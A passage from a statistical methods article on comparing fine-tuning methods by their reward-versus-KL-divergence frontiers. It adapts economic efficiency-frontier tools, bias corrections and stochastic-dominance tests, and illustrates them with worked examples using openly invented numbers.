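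Kneip and colleagues estimate the bias by splitting the runs at random into two halves. They draw a separate envelope around each half, average the scores within each, and compare the result with the average from the full sample. Halving the sample multiplies the bias by a known factor, 2^(1/2) for FDH and 2^(2/3) for DEA, so the change reveals the size of the original bias:

estimated bias = (average from the halves − average from the full sample) / (2^κ − 1)

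Here κ is the exponent in the convergence rate, 1/2 for FDH and 2/3 for DEA. Suppose the full sample gives a mean inefficiency of 0.20 and the halves give 0.17. For FDH, the estimated bias is −0.03/0.41, or −0.07, so the corrected mean is 0.27. For DEA, the corrected mean would be 0.25. Because the bias estimate depends on the split, Simar and Wilson's survey recommends averaging it over many random splits.

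The correction needs a lot of data, especially for FDH. In simulations with one input and one output, corrected 95% intervals contained the true mean this often:

| Observations | DEA | FDH |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87.4% | 47.1% |
| 1,000 | 92.8% | 75.5% |
| 10,000 | 95.7% | 92.0% |

Even with a hundred independent runs, which would be a large sweep for most alignment studies, the FDH interval misses the true value more often than not. Simar and Wilson report that a later refinement substantially improves coverage in small and moderate samples. The refinement adds a little random variation to scores at or near zero, because an envelope always wrongly gives some runs a perfect score.

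For two methods with independent runs, the corresponding test subtracts the difference in estimated biases from the difference in means and divides by the standard error. Skipping the bias correction is riskiest when the sweeps differ in size. Suppose two identical methods have 20 and 80 runs, and each has its own FDH frontier. The bias is twice as large for the smaller sweep, so if it is −0.05 with 80 runs and −0.10 with 20, the method with fewer runs will appear more efficient by 0.05.

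The choice of frontier matters more than the correction. The basic test scores each method's runs against that method's own frontier. If one method's runs all gain 1.0 at some divergence and another's gain between 1.2 and 2.0, the first has no inefficiency there and the second looks inefficient, even though all its runs are better. The test therefore measures how consistently a method reaches its own best performance. An adapted version can score both methods against a common frontier, which is necessary to find out which one loses more reward.

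Much of the bias cancels when both methods are measured against a common frontier, because runs at the same divergence are compared with the same frontier value. If the two sweeps cover divergence in the same way, comparing their mean inefficiency amounts to comparing their mean reward at matched budgets, which needs no theory of envelopes. The special limit theorems are most useful for estimating how inefficient a method is, or for comparing sweeps that cover different ranges of divergence.

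They also allow a test of DEA's assumption that the frontier is concave. The test splits the sample at random, scores one part with FDH and the other with DEA, then checks whether the corrected means differ by more than chance would explain. FDH converges more slowly, so it gets the larger part, about 75 of 100 runs. The result can again depend on the split, so Simar and Wilson suggest making at least 1,000 splits and rejecting concavity at the 5% level if more than 5% of them give a p-value below 0.0025.

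### Points without noise

All these results for full envelopes assume that every observed point is attainable. Seed noise does not violate this assumption. A model that did well because of a lucky seed can still be deployed, so its true reward and divergence are attainable. The frontier in this theory is the best that any seed could produce, which may be much better than a typical run.

Evaluation noise violates it and can push the envelope too high. The smoothed and m-out-of-n bootstraps assume the envelope is too low, so they correct it upwards, away from the truth. In the earlier example with 20 runs and a noise of 0.1, the envelope was 0.06 too high on average before any correction.

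Scoring the models on enough prompts to make evaluation noise small compared with the gaps between the best runs can reduce this problem. Otherwise, the frontier model has to include noise explicitly. Simar and Wilson's survey lists several recent methods that do this with few assumptions about the frontier's shape, but separating noise from inefficiency requires further assumptions about how each is distributed.

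### When several configurations nearly tie

Another way to define a frontier is to average over seeds first. The frontier at a given budget is then the highest true mean reward of any configuration within that budget. The bootstrap handles each configuration's mean well if there are enough seeds, but it works poorly for the maximum of several means when the best ones are close.

Suppose two configurations both have a true mean of 1.0, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The higher of the two estimates is then 0.056 too high on average. If the observed means are 1.10 and 0.95, the bootstrap treats the gap of 0.15 as real, so the second configuration rarely has the higher mean in a resample. The resampled maximum averages only 0.010 above the observed one, which is less than a fifth of the true bias. More seeds would not solve this, because chance gaps between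 tied configurations shrink at the same rate as the standard error.

Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, prove a general result that covers this case. When estimates have normal errors in large samples, the standard bootstrap works for a function of them only if the function is differentiable at the true values. The maximum of two means is differentiable when one is clearly larger, since small changes to the other don't affect it. It is not differentiable at a tie, because raising either mean raises the maximum but lowering only one leaves it unchanged. Their examples also include a measure based on the least concave curve above a function, which is the type of curve used in DEA.

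Their remedy uses the bootstrap only for the errors in the means and handles the kink separately. For a maximum, it works as follows:

1. List the configurations whose observed means are close to the highest.
2. Redraw the seeds and calculate how far each listed configuration's mean moves from its own observed value.
3. Record the largest of these movements, and repeat.

In the example, if "close" means within 0.2, both configurations are on the list. The largest movement then averages 0.056, which matches the true bias. If the second mean were 0.6, only the leader would be on the list, and the method would be an ordinary bootstrap of the leader's mean. The cut-off should shrink as the number of seeds grows, but more slowly than the standard error. The method misses real ties if the cut-off is too narrow, and poor configurations inflate the estimated bias if it is too wide.

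*Uniform inference for value functions* (2019) applies the same strategy to functions that give the best achievable value at each setting of another variable. A frontier is one such function, with the budget as that variable. The paper's bootstrap also uses the choices that come close to the maximum.

Masten and Poirier (2019), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, use an adjusted bootstrap to put a lower confidence band under an entire estimated frontier. Their frontier shows how far a study's assumptions can be relaxed before its conclusion no longer follows, and their example is the effect of being a child soldier on later wages. A 95% band lies below the whole true curve in about 95% of repeated experiments. For a training method, it would give a lower bound on the best configuration's reward at every budget in the range, provided that each configuration has enough seeds for its mean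 to have roughly normal errors.

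## Can bad luck be told apart from inefficiency?

FDH and DEA have no noise term, so they count everything between a run and the frontier as inefficiency. Some of that gap may be bad luck. Meeusen and van den Broeck proposed a model that allows for both, and so, in the same year, did Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*. For training runs, their stochastic frontier model becomes:

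reward = f(KL) + v − u

Here f(KL) is the frontier's height at the run's divergence. The noise v is as likely to help a run as to hurt it. The inefficiency u is zero or more. A run can land above the frontier if its good luck outweighs its inefficiency.

The usual version assumes that v is normal with standard deviation σv and that u is half-normal, meaning the absolute value of a normal draw with standard deviation σu. Most runs then lose a little reward and a few lose a lot. The average loss is about 0.8σu, or 0.16 reward units if σu is 0.2. The model is fitted by maximum likelihood, which finds the curve and the two spreads that make the observed rewards most probable. Few if any alignment studies have done this, so the training-run figures that follow are calculated from invented numbers.

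### Inferring inefficiency from skewness

Separating bad luck from inefficiency requires looking at the vertical gaps between all the runs and the curve together, because a single gap does not show how much of it is luck. Noise scatters runs evenly above and below the average, while inefficiency only pulls them down, which gives the distribution of gaps a long lower tail.

The third central moment, the average of the cubed deviations from the mean, measures this lopsidedness. Symmetric noise contributes nothing to it. A formula in Aigner and colleagues gives the contribution of half-normal inefficiency:

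third moment = −0.218 σu³

A third moment of −0.0017 implies that σu is 0.2. Subtracting the variance due to inefficiency, 0.363σu², from the total variance of the gaps gives σv².

The third moment is hard to estimate because cubing magnifies extreme values. With 36 runs, σu = 0.2 and σv = 0.1, its standard error is about 0.0020, which is larger than the moment's absolute value. An estimate one standard error below the true value would give a σu of 0.26, and an estimate one standard error above it would be positive, which does not correspond to any σu.

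Economists call a positive third moment the wrong skew. The maximum-likelihood estimate of σu is then exactly zero, and the model rates every run as fully efficient. Simar and Wilson (2005), in *Estimation and Inference in Cross-Sectional, Stochastic Frontier Models*, simulated how often this happens when the model is correct and inefficiency really exists:

| Observations | σu²/σv² = 1 | σu²/σv² = 2 | σu²/σv² = 10 |
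|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39% | 32% | 11% |
| 50 | 38% | 22% | 2% |
| 100 | 30% | 14% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The invented example has a ratio of 4, so with 25 runs the method would fail somewhere between 11% and 32% of the time.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and find inefficiency where there is none. If no run is inefficient, about half of all samples will, by chance, have the skew that inefficiency would produce. With 25 runs and σv = 0.1, the third-moment formula would give an average inefficiency of 0.09 or more in about a quarter of all samples.

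Simar and Wilson knew of no published paper that reported an estimate of zero, although correct models should often produce one. They suspect that researchers who meet the wrong skew collect another sample or change the model, which biases the published results. They recommend collecting more data instead. Economists still disagree about what the wrong skew means. *The wrong skewness problem in stochastic frontier analysis* (Papadopoulos and Parmeter, 2023) describes one school that treats it as an unlucky sample and another that treats it as a sign that inefficiency has an unusual distribution.

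### Scoring a single run

Even with the curve and both spreads known, one still has to split each run's gap into luck and inefficiency. Jondrow, Lovell and colleagues (1982), in *On the Estimation of Technical Inefficiency in the Stochastic Frontier Production Function*, proposed using the average value of u among all runs with the same gap. If a run is d below the frontier (with d negative for a run above it), the half-normal model gives:

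μ* = d · σu² / (σu² + σv²)

σ*² = σu²σv² / (σu² + σv²)

estimated u = μ* + σ* · φ(μ*/σ*) / Φ(μ*/σ*)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. The first line assigns part of the gap to inefficiency, in proportion to inefficiency's share of the total spread. The last term raises the estimate because u cannot be negative.

With σu = 0.2 and σv = 0.1, μ* is 0.8d and σ* is 0.089. For a run 0.1 below the frontier, the estimated inefficiency is 0.08 + 0.029, or about 0.11. For a run 0.1 above it, the estimate is −0.08 + 0.129, or about 0.05.

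| Position of the run | Estimated inefficiency | Range containing u 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the frontier | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.42 |
| 0.1 below | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
| On the frontier | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| 0.1 above | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.15 |

The run 0.1 above the frontier must have had at least 0.1 of good luck. It probably had slightly more, offset by some inefficiency, so its inefficiency score is positive. The run 0.3 below the frontier scores less than 0.3 because some of its shortfall was probably bad luck. The scores are therefore closer together than the rewards. For example, the runs 0.1 below and 0.1 above the frontier differ by 0.2 in reward but only 0.06 in estimated inefficiency.

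This shrinkage does not change the ranking. Jondrow and colleagues note that the estimate changes monotonically with the gap, so ranking runs by estimated inefficiency gives the same order as ranking them by raw distance from the curve. The model adds a measure of how unreliable that order is. In the example, there is a 23% chance that the run 0.1 above the frontier is really the less efficient of the two.

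Extreme cases are clearer. Jondrow and colleagues applied the formula to 111 steam-electric power plants, where the ratio of σu² to σv² was 4.4, close to the ratio of 4 in the example. On a logarithmic scale, the worst plant had an estimated inefficiency of 0.37 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.47), while the best plant's interval ran from almost zero to 0.06. But the worst plant was about four standard deviations from the mean, and most plants were much harder to tell apart.

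Adding more plants would improve the estimates of the curve and the two spreads, but it would not narrow these intervals much, because each plant would still have only one gap, which mixes luck with inefficiency.

### Is an unlucky seed noise?

Aigner and colleagues used the example of a farmer who loses a crop to a storm. Ordinary efficiency scores would make this farmer look inefficient, while their model treats the storm as bad luck. In fine-tuning, whether a bad random seed also counts as bad luck depends on what the experimenter wants to choose.

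Someone ranking training recipes by their average result should treat the effect of the seed as noise, because the next person to use a recipe will draw a new seed, and the old one does little to predict the new result. The noise v then includes both seed and evaluation noise, and f is the highest *average* reward that any recipe reaches at a given divergence.

For someone choosing a trained model to deploy, the seed's effect is real because it is fixed in the model's weights and affects every conversation. In this case, v includes only evaluation noise, and f is the highest reward that any single trained model could reach. This frontier is higher because it includes the gains from lucky seeds.

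In the earlier example, seed noise of 0.08 and evaluation noise of 0.06 combine to 0.1. The best recipe produces one model 0.08 above its average and another 0.08 below. Someone ranking recipes uses σv = 0.1 and counts both models as having zero inefficiency. Someone choosing a model to deploy uses σv = 0.06 and counts the 0.16 gap between them as a real difference.

The standard model also assumes that luck is symmetric, but variation between seeds may not be. One of the three seeds Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried, for example, often left out the final line and scored well below the others. Occasional failures like this create a long lower tail, which the model counts as inefficiency.

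A single failed run can make bad luck look like inefficiency. Suppose 24 runs have no inefficiency and symmetric noise of 0.1, and a 25th run falls 0.4 short because its training broke down. The third-moment formula then gives σu = 0.20 and σv = 0.03, so it attributes almost all the scatter to inefficiency. One remedy is to model the noise with a distribution that allows occasional extreme values, such as Student's t. *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* lists this distribution among the alternatives economists have tried.

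That 2024 paper also describes models in which inefficiency depends on a firm's characteristics. A similar model of training runs could allow for a higher failure rate at high divergence.

### What repeated seeds add

Repeated seeds let us estimate σv without relying on skewness. Economists do the same with panel data, which follow each firm over several years. Schmidt and Sickles (1984), in *Production Frontiers and Panel Data*, list three weaknesses of observing each firm only once. The estimate of a firm's inefficiency never becomes exact, the results depend on assumed distributions, and the model must assume that inefficiency is unrelated to inputs. Panel data can avoid all three. A firm that falls short every year is probably inefficient, whatever the shape of the distribution.

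A configuration corresponds to a firm, and its seeds to years. If the slope of the frontier is known, one can adjust every run's reward to a common divergence and then calculate:

σv² = sum of squared deviations from each configuration's own mean / (runs − configurations)

Suppose an experimenter trains 12 configurations with three seeds each and estimates σv = 0.1. The divisor is 36 − 12 = 24, which gives a 95% interval for σv of 0.08 to 0.14 if the noise is normal. This estimate includes seed noise and evaluation noise, so it suits a ranking of recipes. If all the models answered the same prompts, the estimate leaves out the evaluation noise they share.

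Each configuration's mean has a standard error of 0.1/√3, or 0.058. Replacing σv with this value in the single-run formula gives an estimated inefficiency of 0.10 for a configuration averaging 0.1 below the frontier and 0.02 for one averaging 0.1 above it. With single runs, the estimates were 0.11 and 0.05.

Schmidt and Sickles also show how to avoid assuming a distribution for u, by treating the firm with the highest average as fully efficient and measuring every other firm's shortfall from it. With only a few seeds, this approach is also subject to the winner's curse. If all 12 configurations were equally good, the highest mean would be about 0.09 above the average by luck, so the estimated average inefficiency would be about 0.09 instead of zero. More seeds per configuration would reduce this error, but more configurations would increase it.

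Their main method also cannot separate a firm's inefficiency from anything else about the firm that stays the same every year. A configuration's penalty largely fixes its divergence, so its average reward reflects both its inefficiency and its place on the curve. One solution is to treat a whole *method* as the firm and train it at several penalties. But the simplest version of this assumes that the gap between any two methods is the same at every divergence, so it cannot represent methods whose curves cross.

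### Errors in the measured divergence

The stochastic frontier model puts noise in the reward but treats KL as exact. Errors in KL make the fitted curve too flat, because the runs with the highest measured divergence tend to be those whose divergence the evaluator overestimated. For a straight line with normally distributed divergences and errors, a standard result gives the size of the bias:

fitted slope = true slope × variance of true KL / (variance of true KL + variance of error)

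If true divergences have a standard deviation of 1.5 nats and the errors in measuring them have a standard deviation of 0.75 nats, a true slope of 0.15 is estimated as 0.12. The fitted line is then 0.09 too high for runs 3 nats below the average divergence and 0.09 too low for runs 3 nats above it. This makes runs that stayed close to the reference policy look inefficient and runs that moved far from it look better than they are. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the slope would fall by less than 2%, so scoring the models on more prompts can largely solve the problem.

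Random seeds can flatten the curve just as measurement error does. If a new seed changes a model's true divergence but not its reward, the run shifts along the divergence axis, and more evaluation won't correct it. Averaging reward and divergence over several seeds reduces this effect.

### A concave curve with noise

The original model also requires the researcher to choose a formula for f, such as a straight line or a square root. Kuosmanen and Kortelainen developed an alternative called StoNED (stochastic nonparametric envelopment of data), which combines the flexible concave curve of DEA with the noise term of the stochastic frontier model. *pyStoNED* (2021), which introduces a software package for the method, sets out four steps:

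1. Fit a curve through the middle of the data by least squares. It can take any shape that rises and is concave.
2. Estimate the average inefficiency from the gaps between the runs and this curve.
3. Raise the curve by that amount to get the frontier.
4. Estimate each run's inefficiency from its gap, as Jondrow and colleagues do.

One lucky score distorts StoNED's curve less than DEA's frontier, because every run affects StoNED's curve while DEA depends on the few best runs. Concavity is a safe assumption for the best frontier over all policies, though not always for the frontier of a single method.

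The second step still has to separate noise from inefficiency, usually by assuming that inefficiency follows a half-normal distribution and using the skewness of the gaps. In the example with 36 runs, the correct upward shift is 0.16. If the estimated third moment were off by one standard error, the estimated shift would be zero or about 0.21, depending on the direction of the error. StoNED can therefore estimate the frontier's shape better than its height. A wrong height changes every run's gap by the same amount, so it affects the inefficiency scores but not the order of the runs.

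### How much depends on the assumed distributions?

If the assumed distribution of u is wrong, the scores can be wrong even in a large sample. *Technical efficiency and inefficiency* (2019) considers a case in which inefficiency takes only a few separate values but the researcher assumes a smooth exponential distribution. It concludes that the estimated efficiencies, and the rankings based on them, "might be all wrong". Training could produce inefficiency of this kind if most runs succeed and a few fail outright.

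*Stochastic Frontier Meets Breakdown Frontier* (Acerenza and Rosas, 2026) adapts Masten and Poirier's breakdown frontier to these models. One number measures how far the true distribution of noise may depart from the assumed one, and a second does so for inefficiency. The breakdown frontier marks the largest combinations of the two departures under which a conclusion still holds.

They applied this to 43 rice producers in the Philippines between 1990 and 1997, using three common distributions for inefficiency. They first tested the conclusion that a producer's efficiency is at least as high as the model's estimate. It failed under even the smallest departure from the assumptions, with all three distributions. This follows from how they set up the test and would happen with any data set. The estimate is the lowest possible value when the assumptions hold exactly, so any departure allows a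 lower one.

Acerenza and Rosas's results for fixed thresholds are more informative. At the median gap, the estimated efficiency was 0.80 under the half-normal model and 0.84 under the other two. The conclusion that efficiency is at least 0.70 held under all three models despite some departure from the assumed noise distribution. The conclusion that it is at least 0.80 failed with any such departure under the half-normal model, and held under the other two only for a much smaller departure. When the researchers also allowed a moderate departure from the assumed distribution of inefficiency, even the 0.70 conclusion failed under the half-normal model.

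The three standard models disagreed by less than 0.05 at every point reported, so comparing only a few familiar distributions would have made the results look safer than they were. The analysis may still understate the problem because it keeps the fitted frontier fixed, and different assumptions about luck would also change the frontier's height. *Nonparametric Tests of Tail Behavior in Stochastic Frontier Models* (2020) recommends checking the skewness and then testing the tails of both distributions before choosing a model. But tail tests depend on rare observations, and a small sweep has few of them.

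### Are a few dozen runs enough?

A few dozen runs with one seed each are too few to separate luck from inefficiency by skewness. In simulations by Simar and Wilson, tests often missed inefficiency even with 100 observations. A likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level detected it 14% of the time when σu² equalled σv², 27% when σu² was twice as large and 89% when it was ten times as large. The more common Wald test found inefficiency in 21% of samples that had none.

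Their results for individual scores were also poor. With 100 observations and equal σu² and σv², the usual 95% intervals contained the true expected efficiency only 55% to 66% of the time. One reason is that the interval shrinks to a single point at full efficiency whenever the estimate of σu is zero. A bootstrap that repeatedly generates new data from the fitted model and refits the model had coverage of 89% to 98%, but it relies on the assumed distributions being correct.

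Bad luck is harder to tell apart from inefficiency when the frontier's height also has to be estimated. Aigner and colleagues simulated samples of 50 with a true σu² of 0.41. Their estimates of σu² averaged 0.47 when the model was given the correct height, but only 0.12 when the height was estimated too. The estimated height averaged 0.55 instead of 1.0. This was one of their worst cases, but in the other cases, too, the errors in σu² were larger when the height was unknown.

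The same few dozen runs are much more useful if each configuration is repeated with several seeds. Suppose again that σu = 0.2 for the differences between configurations and σv = 0.1 for the noise. With 12 configurations and three seeds each, a standard analysis of variance would detect differences between configurations about 90% of the time, provided that the runs have similar divergences or the frontier's slope is well known. This test doesn't require skewness or a half-normal distribution.

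Neither approach can detect a loss that all the runs share. If every configuration fell 0.3 short of the best possible reward, the gaps would have no extra skew and the configurations would not differ, so the fitted frontier would be 0.3 too low. At moderate divergence, comparing the frontier with the ceiling calculated from the reference policy's responses would reveal the loss, because that ceiling does not depend on how well the runs were trained.

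## When do the data show that one method dominates another?

Method A's estimated frontier can lie above method B's over a whole range of divergence even though the true frontiers cross, so a claim of dominance needs a test of how large a lead must be to be convincing. The tests below compare each method's mean reward over seeds at a few divergence budgets, with settings chosen in advance. The errors in these means are roughly normal, so the tests avoid the problems of bootstrapping a frontier drawn through the best runs.

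### Which hypothesis has to be rejected?

Economists have the same problem when they compare incomes in two countries. One distribution stochastically dominates another if, at every income level, a smaller share of its people fall below that level. Most tests use dominance as the null hypothesis. Davidson and Duclos (2013) object in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* that such a test can never establish dominance, which remains "either contradicted or uncontradicted".

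When a test's null hypothesis is "A dominates B", a noisier experiment is less likely to reject that hypothesis if it is false. Suppose A truly leads by 0.10 at 4 nats but trails by 0.05 at 8 nats, so A does not dominate B. If each estimated gap has a standard error of 0.05, a 5% test would reject dominance only about 17% of the time. If using fewer seeds doubled the standard error to 0.10, the test would reject it only about 7% of the time.

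Davidson and Duclos therefore start from the opposite hypothesis, that A does *not* dominate B. This means that there is at least one budget where A is not ahead. If the data rule that out, only dominance is left. The test has three steps:

1. At each budget, divide the estimated gap by its standard error to get a t statistic.
2. Take the smallest of these.
3. Conclude that A dominates B if even the smallest exceeds the ordinary critical value for a single one-sided test.

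Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, and it needs no correction for the number of budgets. If A does not truly lead at 8 nats, we can falsely claim dominance only if the test at 8 nats wrongly finds a lead. That happens at most 5% of the time, whatever the results at the other budgets. *Simultaneous inference of correlated marginal tests using intersection-union or union-intersection test principle* (2021) notes that this limit also holds when the tests are correlated.

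The drawback is low power. Suppose A truly leads by 0.15 at each of five budgets, with five seeds per method and a standard error of 0.05. A would pass at any one budget about 86% of the time, but at all five only about half the time if the errors are independent. *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1995) constructs intersection–union tests that are always more powerful than the standard likelihood-ratio test when the covariances of the errors are known. With five seeds they are not known, and the smallest-t test is much easier to explain.

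### A comparison at five budgets

In this invented example, an experimenter trains each method with five seeds at each of five budgets, using separate runs throughout. Each gap, A's mean reward minus B's, has an estimated standard error of 0.05. Five runs per method give eight degrees of freedom, so the one-sided 5% critical value is 1.86. A Bonferroni correction for five tests raises it to 2.90. The last two columns give 95% lower limits for the gap, first for each budget alone and then for all five together.

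| Budget | Gap | t | Lower limit, one budget | Lower limit, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 0.12 | 2.4 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 4 nats | 0.15 | 3.0 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 6 nats | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| 8 nats | 0.06 | 1.2 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| 10 nats | 0.02 | 0.4 | −0.07 | −0.12 |

A is ahead at every budget, which many papers would call dominance, but the smallest t statistic is only 0.4, so the data do not show that A dominates B. The data do not contradict dominance either, because B is nowhere ahead. Davidson and Duclos describe this case, in which a researcher can reject neither dominance nor its absence. It arises when one gap is clearly positive and another is close to zero.

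The data do support three narrower claims. The average gap is 0.09 and, if the budgets are independent, its standard error is 0.05/√5, or 0.022. This gives a t statistic of about 4, so A is better on average over these budgets. A is also better at one budget or more, because the gap at 4 nats passes the Bonferroni test. This claim needs the correction because the experimenter searched five budgets for a lead. A developer who chose 6 nats before the experiment needs only the result at that budget, where A passes the ordinary test.

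The lowest entry in the table's fourth column, −0.073 before rounding, is also a valid 95% lower limit for A's *smallest* lead, by the same reasoning that justifies the intersection–union test. A could therefore trail B at some budget, but probably by no more than 0.073. That may be enough for a developer to know if a shortfall of that size would not matter in practice.

Proving dominance outright would take many training runs. If the true gap at 10 nats is 0.02, detecting it with 80% probability would take about 190 seeds per method.

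### Pointwise and simultaneous bands

Plots often show a shaded band around each curve. A pointwise 95% band contains the true value at any one budget in 95% of repeated experiments, but it contains the whole true curve less often, in only 77% of experiments with five independent budgets. A simultaneous 95% band contains the true values at all the budgets in 95% of experiments.

*Simultaneous Confidence Bands* (Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller, 2017) shows that in large samples the usual bands are all the estimate plus or minus c standard errors, and differ only in c. For two-sided 95% bands over five budgets with independent errors, c is 3.33 for a projection band (derived from a joint confidence region for all five values), 2.58 for a Bonferroni band, and 2.57 for a sup-t band. Pointwise bands use 1.96.

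To find c for a sup-t band, one redraws the seeds many times and each time records the largest error in the gap at any budget, measured in standard errors. The value that 95% of these maxima stay below is c. When errors at different budgets rise and fall together, the maximum is usually smaller, so the sup-t band narrows while the Bonferroni band does not. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller prove that the sup-t band is narrower than the other two in large samples, even in nonlinear models.

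A band around the gap between the methods is better than a separate band around each method, because separate bands can overlap even when the gap is significant. In the example, if both methods are equally noisy, each mean has a standard error of 0.035, and the two pointwise 95% intervals overlap unless the means differ by about 0.16. The gap of 0.15 at 4 nats would look inconclusive on a plot of these intervals, although its t statistic is 3.0.

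A simultaneous band shows at which budgets A leads and by how much. It is stricter than necessary for testing whether A leads at every budget, because an intersection–union test needs only pointwise limits. If the band's lower limit is above zero at every budget, A dominates, but A can pass the test even when that limit is below zero at some budgets.

### Why the range has to come first

No experiment can show that one method is strictly ahead all the way down to zero divergence, because every method starts at the reference policy and the gap there is zero. Davidson and Duclos found the same problem at the ends of income distributions, where both curves must meet. At the lowest observed income, the t statistic is close to 1 however large the sample, so a test over the full range can never establish dominance. They recommend testing over a restricted range instead.

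The researcher should choose that range for practical reasons, before seeing the results. In the example, A passes at 2, 4 and 6 nats, which would count as dominance if the researcher had planned to test only those budgets. But false claims become common if the researcher can pick the budgets afterwards. If the two methods were identical, A would still pass at one or more of five independent budgets 23% of the time.

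An experimenter can legitimately use the data to choose how far a claim extends by fixing one end of the range in advance and extending it one budget at a time until a test fails. The chance of extending it to a budget where A is not ahead stays below 5%, because the tests would have to pass at the first such budget. In the example, starting at 2 nats and moving up supports a lead at every tested budget from 2 to 6 nats, while starting at 10 nats and moving down supports no claim because the test at 10 nats fails.

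Davidson and Duclos compare a limit found this way to the end of a confidence interval. The limit reflects how informative the data are and tends to move outward as the sample grows. A failure to show dominance beyond 6 nats is therefore not evidence that the curves cross there.

Both methods also need runs across the whole range. If B's runs stop at 7 nats, an FDH frontier extends B's last reward as a flat line to 10 nats, and A can rank higher there because nobody trained B that far.

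Even then, the curves could cross between the five tested budgets. A frontier cannot fall as the budget rises, so if A's frontier at 2 nats is higher than B's at 4 nats, A leads everywhere in between. Most comparisons don't show a lead that large, so it is usually more accurate to say only that A leads at the tested budgets. Testing budgets that are closer together leaves less room for an unseen crossing.

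### Bringing runs to the same budget

Runs rarely end at exactly the divergence an experimenter wants, and one solution is to interpolate between them. If a method has runs at 4 and 7 nats, its estimated reward at 5 nats is two thirds of the first run's reward plus one third of the second's. If each run's reward has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.75σ, because it averages two runs.

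Linear interpolation also biases the estimated gain downward, because a straight line between two points on a concave curve lies below the curve. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best possible frontier is gain = √(2KL), which gives 3.16 at 5 nats. Suppose two identical methods follow this curve, but A has runs at 4 and 7 nats and B only at 2 and 10. Interpolation at 5 nats then gives 3.13 for A and 2.93 for B, so A appears to lead by about 0.2.

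Giving both methods the same spacing would remove this false lead, but adding more seeds would not. Interpolating against √KL instead of KL would also remove the bias completely in this example, because gain is linear in √KL. Real frontiers may not follow the formula, but they usually flatten in a similar way.

Estimates at neighbouring budgets may also rely on the same runs. If the experimenter estimates rewards at both 5 and 6 nats from runs at 4 and 7, the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The two estimates therefore provide far less evidence than two independent ones would.

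Alternatively, one can train towards a target KL, by adjusting the penalty during training or by repeating training with different penalties until the divergence is close. This keeps interpolation error small, but runs still miss the target. If the frontier rises by 0.15 per nat and A's runs end 0.4 nats too high on average, the miss overstates A's reward by 0.06, which is more than the standard error in the five-budget example. Subtracting the slope times the miss corrects for this, and an error in the slope matters little when the miss is small.

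Stopping a run as soon as its *measured* KL reaches the target causes a subtler error. The first measurement to reach the target is often too high, so the model's true divergence tends to be below the target. A method with noisier KL measurements therefore stops earlier and gets less reward. Measuring the finished model again on fresh prompts shows its true divergence.

It therefore seems better to train close to a few preset targets, re-measure, and make a small correction than to interpolate across wide gaps. This takes more work for DPO, which has no KL controller to adjust during training, so the experimenter has to search over β.

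### When the budgets are checkpoints of the same runs

The five-budget example used 25 runs per method. A cheaper experiment would train five runs per method and save a checkpoint from each as it passed 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 nats. A run with a lucky seed may then be too high at all five budgets, which changes the standard error of the average gap. If each pair of budgets has correlation ρ, it becomes

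standard error of the average = 0.05 · √[(1 + 4ρ)/5]

| Correlation between budgets | Standard error of the average gap | t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.039 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.046 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 1.8 |

With a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the t-statistic for the average gap barely exceeds the critical value of 1.86, and with perfect correlation it falls below it. The experimenter can account for the correlation without estimating ρ by averaging each run's reward over the five budgets and comparing the resulting five numbers per method with an ordinary t-test.

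The dominance test stays valid when the budgets share runs, with the same critical value at each budget, and its power may improve. In the earlier case where A truly leads by 0.15 everywhere, the chance of passing at all five budgets rises from about half towards 86% as the correlation between budgets approaches 1. But a lucky set of runs can also produce a lead at every budget, so five positive gaps are weaker evidence than they would be with separate runs.

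Statisticians who study functional data treat each run's whole curve as one observation. *Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Functional Data Using the Gaussian Kinematic Formula* (2019) includes bands for the difference between the average curves of two independent groups, which is the comparison needed here. *Fast and Fair Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Functional Parameters* (Liebl and Reimherr, 2019) provides bands with a correction for small samples. These bands can also be "fair", which means they divide the risk of error evenly between parts of the range. Without this property, a band might be reliable at low divergence but have most of its errors at high divergence. If the curves are built from checkpoints, the result still describes training paths, not finished models.

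### What summary rankings hide

Because dominance is hard to prove, researchers often reduce each frontier to a single number. The average gap over a range of budgets is the easiest to interpret and usually the most precise. But when the curves cross, a lead at one budget can cancel a deficit at another, so an average of zero can mean either that the two methods are identical or that each is much better in half of the range.

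**Hypervolume** is the area between a frontier and a reference point that marks the worst values of interest, here a maximum divergence and a minimum reward. The ranking can depend on where that point lies. The invented table of three methods near the start gave A rewards of 0.8, 1.4 and 1.8 at 2, 5 and 10 nats, and B rewards of 0.5, 1.3 and 2.0. With step-shaped frontiers and a minimum reward of zero, the areas are:

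| Maximum divergence | A's area | B's area |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| 12 nats | 13.0 | 12.0 |
| 20 nats | 27.4 | 28.0 |

Moving the edge past 17 nats reverses the ranking, although no run went beyond 10. With the edge at 10 nats, B's best result, also at 10, adds nothing to its area because the step it starts has no width. Hypervolume is also biased upward, because the frontier is drawn through the best noisy points.

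**The share of bootstrap draws in which A dominates** seems closer to the original question. It is computed by resampling the seeds many times and counting how often A leads at every budget. In the five-budget example, with independent normal errors, A leads at every budget in 56% of draws, B does in almost none, and the curves cross in the other 44%. Reporting all three figures is much more informative than reporting only the first.

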